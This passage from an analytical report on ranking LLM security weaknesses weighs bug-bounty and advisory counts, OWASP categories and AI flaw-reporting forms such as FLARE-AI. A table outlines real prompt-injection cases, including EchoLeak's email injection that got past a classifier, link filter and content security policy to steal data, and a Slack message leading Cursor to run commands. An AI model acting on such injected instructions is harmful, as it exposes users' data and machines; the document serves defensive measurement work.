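| Unbounded consumption | 6 (18.6) | 5 (42.1) | 4 (50.0) | 7 (17.4) |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 (10.5) | 6 (23.7) | 6 (16.4) | 5 (38.9) |
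| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 (0) | 8 (0) | 8 (0) | 8 (0) |

Prompt injection and excessive agency stay in the top three throughout, and vector weaknesses always come last. Poisoning never rises above fifth. The order in between is much less reliable.

Supply chain's first place depends on how one interprets the label. With these severities, it would stay first in the second calculation if at least 25 of the 44 labels were kept after a rereading, but would fall to seventh if only five were. Under the double logarithm, it loses first place even if every label is kept, because a count of 44 then has only about 1.2 times the weight of a count of 20.

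Improper output handling moves from fourth to first because of a single acceptance rate, which is based on 22 policies. The rank of unbounded consumption is even more fragile, since it would move from fourth to first if its guessed acceptance rate were 40% instead of 50%. Dividing by an acceptance rate corrects a real bias, but when the rate is little better than a guess, the correction may introduce an equally large error. Misinformation and system prompt leakage stay at zero whatever rate is used.

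The invented severities have little effect on the first ranking. If every category had the same severity, the only change would be that unbounded consumption would move above improper output handling into a tie for fourth.

The order of the top two in the second calculation isn't reliable either. Ten advisories carry both labels, so excessive agency leads only because ten others carry its label and eight others carry the second-place label. MITRE had the same problem when it ranked weaknesses using only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. MITRE (2025) explains that a single record could change a rank below tenth place, and that the weakness in eleventh place had only four records, so it published ten entries instead of 25.

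### Whether frequent findings deserve priority

The case for putting frequent findings first is fairly strong. If many outsiders with ordinary tools keep finding the same weakness, attackers can find it too. Triage has also confirmed that these flaws are real, which a survey of people's fears cannot do. Frequent weaknesses also take little effort to fix as a class. A framework that blocks unsafe deserialization by default protects every product built on it, and a few such changes could remove a large share of known flaws.

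Disclosure data can help rank two classes of flaw that the same program accepts on the same terms, such as theft of email and theft of files. Programs mostly pay for harm to someone other than the attacker, and such harm is a good reason to give a flaw priority. But bounty hunters look for what pays, so a company could lower a risk's rank just by excluding it. The data therefore can't be used to compare either kind of theft with jailbreaks or false answers, which most programs exclude however much harm they do.

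Rare flaws may also be worse than common ones. The formula includes severity, but Galhardo and colleagues showed that severity has little effect on the result. CVSS severity scores also stop at 10. If one class has 100 flaws that each cost victims $10,000, and another has a single flaw that costs them $50 million, the second class does 50 times as much damage in total. But if the ordinary flaws score 5, the severe one can score at most twice as high. As the rarest class in the data, the second class would also have a normalized frequency of zero, and so a total score of zero.

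It is better to keep rare, severe flaws out of the frequency ranking and judge them on other evidence. OWASP's survey of experts does this for web applications, and a contest for universal jailbreaks does it for one kind of model failure. However, experts may vote for whatever was in the news, and companies that sell protection against a novel threat will be keen to call it severe. Anyone who ranks a rare flaw above a common one should at least have to show an attack that works and estimate the damage it could do.

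The hardest objection to answer is that a ranked list may create the evidence that later supports it. Researchers learn the techniques at the top, toolmakers write tests for them, and platforms label reports with the list's categories. This leads to more findings that fit the list, which can be cited in the next edition.

Suppose two classes of flaws, A and B, always contain 100 flaws each because developers introduce new ones as fast as they fix the old. In the first year, researchers happen to spend 60% of their time on A, and 60% of the findings are in A. If they divide their time each year in proportion to the previous year's findings, the split stays at 60 to 40, even though the classes are equally common. If they divide it in proportion to the square of those findings, which favors the class with more findings more strongly, A's share rises to 69% in the second year, 84% in the third,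 and 96% in the fourth.

This example leaves out developers, who also read real lists and may fix the weaknesses ranked highest. When OWASP reviewed insecure design, a category it added in 2021, it noted improvements in how companies plan for threats, and the category has since dropped two places. A list could therefore reduce the count of whatever it puts first, as OWASP believes has happened with prompt injection. Nobody can predict which effect will be stronger.

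List makers can weaken the loop by asking for data on weaknesses that are not on the list. The web list's data covered about 30 CWEs in 2017, almost 400 in 2021 and 589 in 2025, when contributors could report any weakness. Platforms could similarly pay some researchers to test randomly chosen classes. A simpler remedy is to rank by findings per hour instead of number of findings, though somebody has to record the hours. In the example, A produces 60% of the findings from 60% of the hours, so its rate equals B's and the false lead disappears in the first year.

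### What programs would have to publish

For each product and each class of weakness, a program would need to publish how many reports it received, how many distinct flaws it confirmed, and how many reports it rejected only because they were out of scope. Readers could use the last number to replace the assumed acceptance rates in the worked example with measured ones. The measured rates would still be too high for classes that researchers have stopped reporting because they know the program will reject the reports, so the program should also publish the rules that applied and the dates they changed.

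It would also have to list the products in scope and how long each had been open to testing, since both affect how many reports arrive.

Testing effort is harder to measure because bounty hunters don't record their hours. A company could count the researchers who submitted anything about a product, or the test accounts they opened. It could also pay a few testers to spend a fixed number of hours on each class of weakness, much as Anthropic estimated the hours people spent on its jailbreak contests. Suppose people spend 1,000 hours on injections hidden in email and confirm 20 flaws, then spend 50 hours on false memories planted in an assistant and confirm three. The second class produced three times as many flaws per hour. Three flaws are too few to prove that it's the bigger problem, but they are a good reason to spend more than 50 hours on it next time.

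The categories also need work because they mix different kinds of things. In the OWASP list for language models, prompt injection is a way for an attack to get in, improper output handling is a failed control, and sensitive information disclosure is an effect. One attack can involve all three, so comparing their counts doesn't show which kind of attack is most common. This overlap is partly why many of the GitHub advisories have more than one label. OWASP found a similar mix of causes and symptoms among CWEs and tried to build its web categories around causes.

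Separate fields would solve this more fully. The table shows how they would describe four of the flaws that researchers have published.

| Case | Entry point | Failed control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from a stranger | Injection classifier, link filter, content security policy | Theft of private data |
| Cursor, new settings file | Message in a Slack channel | Approval before creating the file | Commands run on the developer's computer |
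| Bard, other users' images | Attacker's own request | Check on who owns the image | Access to private pictures |
| Google Cloud, overloaded server | Attacker's own request | Limit on repeated elements | Slow service for others |

Each field could then have its own ranking. A company deciding which inputs to distrust would look at entry points, and one deciding which safeguards to build would look at failed controls. An insurer might care only about effects.

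### Shared forms for AI flaws

In 2025 Longpre and others proposed standardized reports for AI flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends report templates, along with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and coordination centers that pass each report to everyone it affects. The centers would use tags, so Meta could subscribe to reports about a particular version of its Llama model, and a government agency could subscribe to those that affect cybersecurity.

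Longpre and colleagues built the reporting system FLARE-AI after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. Their survey of 12 existing systems shows why data from different sources are hard to combine. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for its exact version or how the person was using it. Developers told the researchers they need those details because a model such as Claude may behave differently on its own website than inside another company's coding tool.

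FLARE-AI requires only six fields and shows others, up to 30 in total, depending on the first few answers. The experts had disagreed about the form's length, with people who report flaws wanting it short and people who receive reports wanting enough detail for triage. The system then produces a machine-readable file that records flaws, tactics, impacts and harms under separate headings. This comes close to separating the entry point, the failed control and the effect, but "flaw" could still cover either a model's mistake or a missing safeguard, so a statistician would probably want to divide it further.

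Sending one report to several companies would also help with flaws that their products share. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon and advised the project, told the university that a person who finds a problem in one system usually doesn't check whether other vendors have the same structural weakness. As a result, five companies might record the same weakness as five unrelated flaws, or four of them might never hear of it.

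Adoption of FLARE-AI has only begun. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, along with CERT, MITRE and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, but their involvement doesn't commit the companies to using its form for their bounty programs. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the system as a demo when it opened in July 2026, with reports reaching only a few organizations.

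Even wide adoption wouldn't produce the statistics that a ranking needs. A form can record what someone found, but not the hours other people spent searching without finding anything. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, nine of the 12 existing systems offer a path to public disclosure but FLARE-AI doesn't, so any public count would depend on the organizations that receive its reports. Common fields would at least let those organizations combine their counts without first having to agree on what each label meant.
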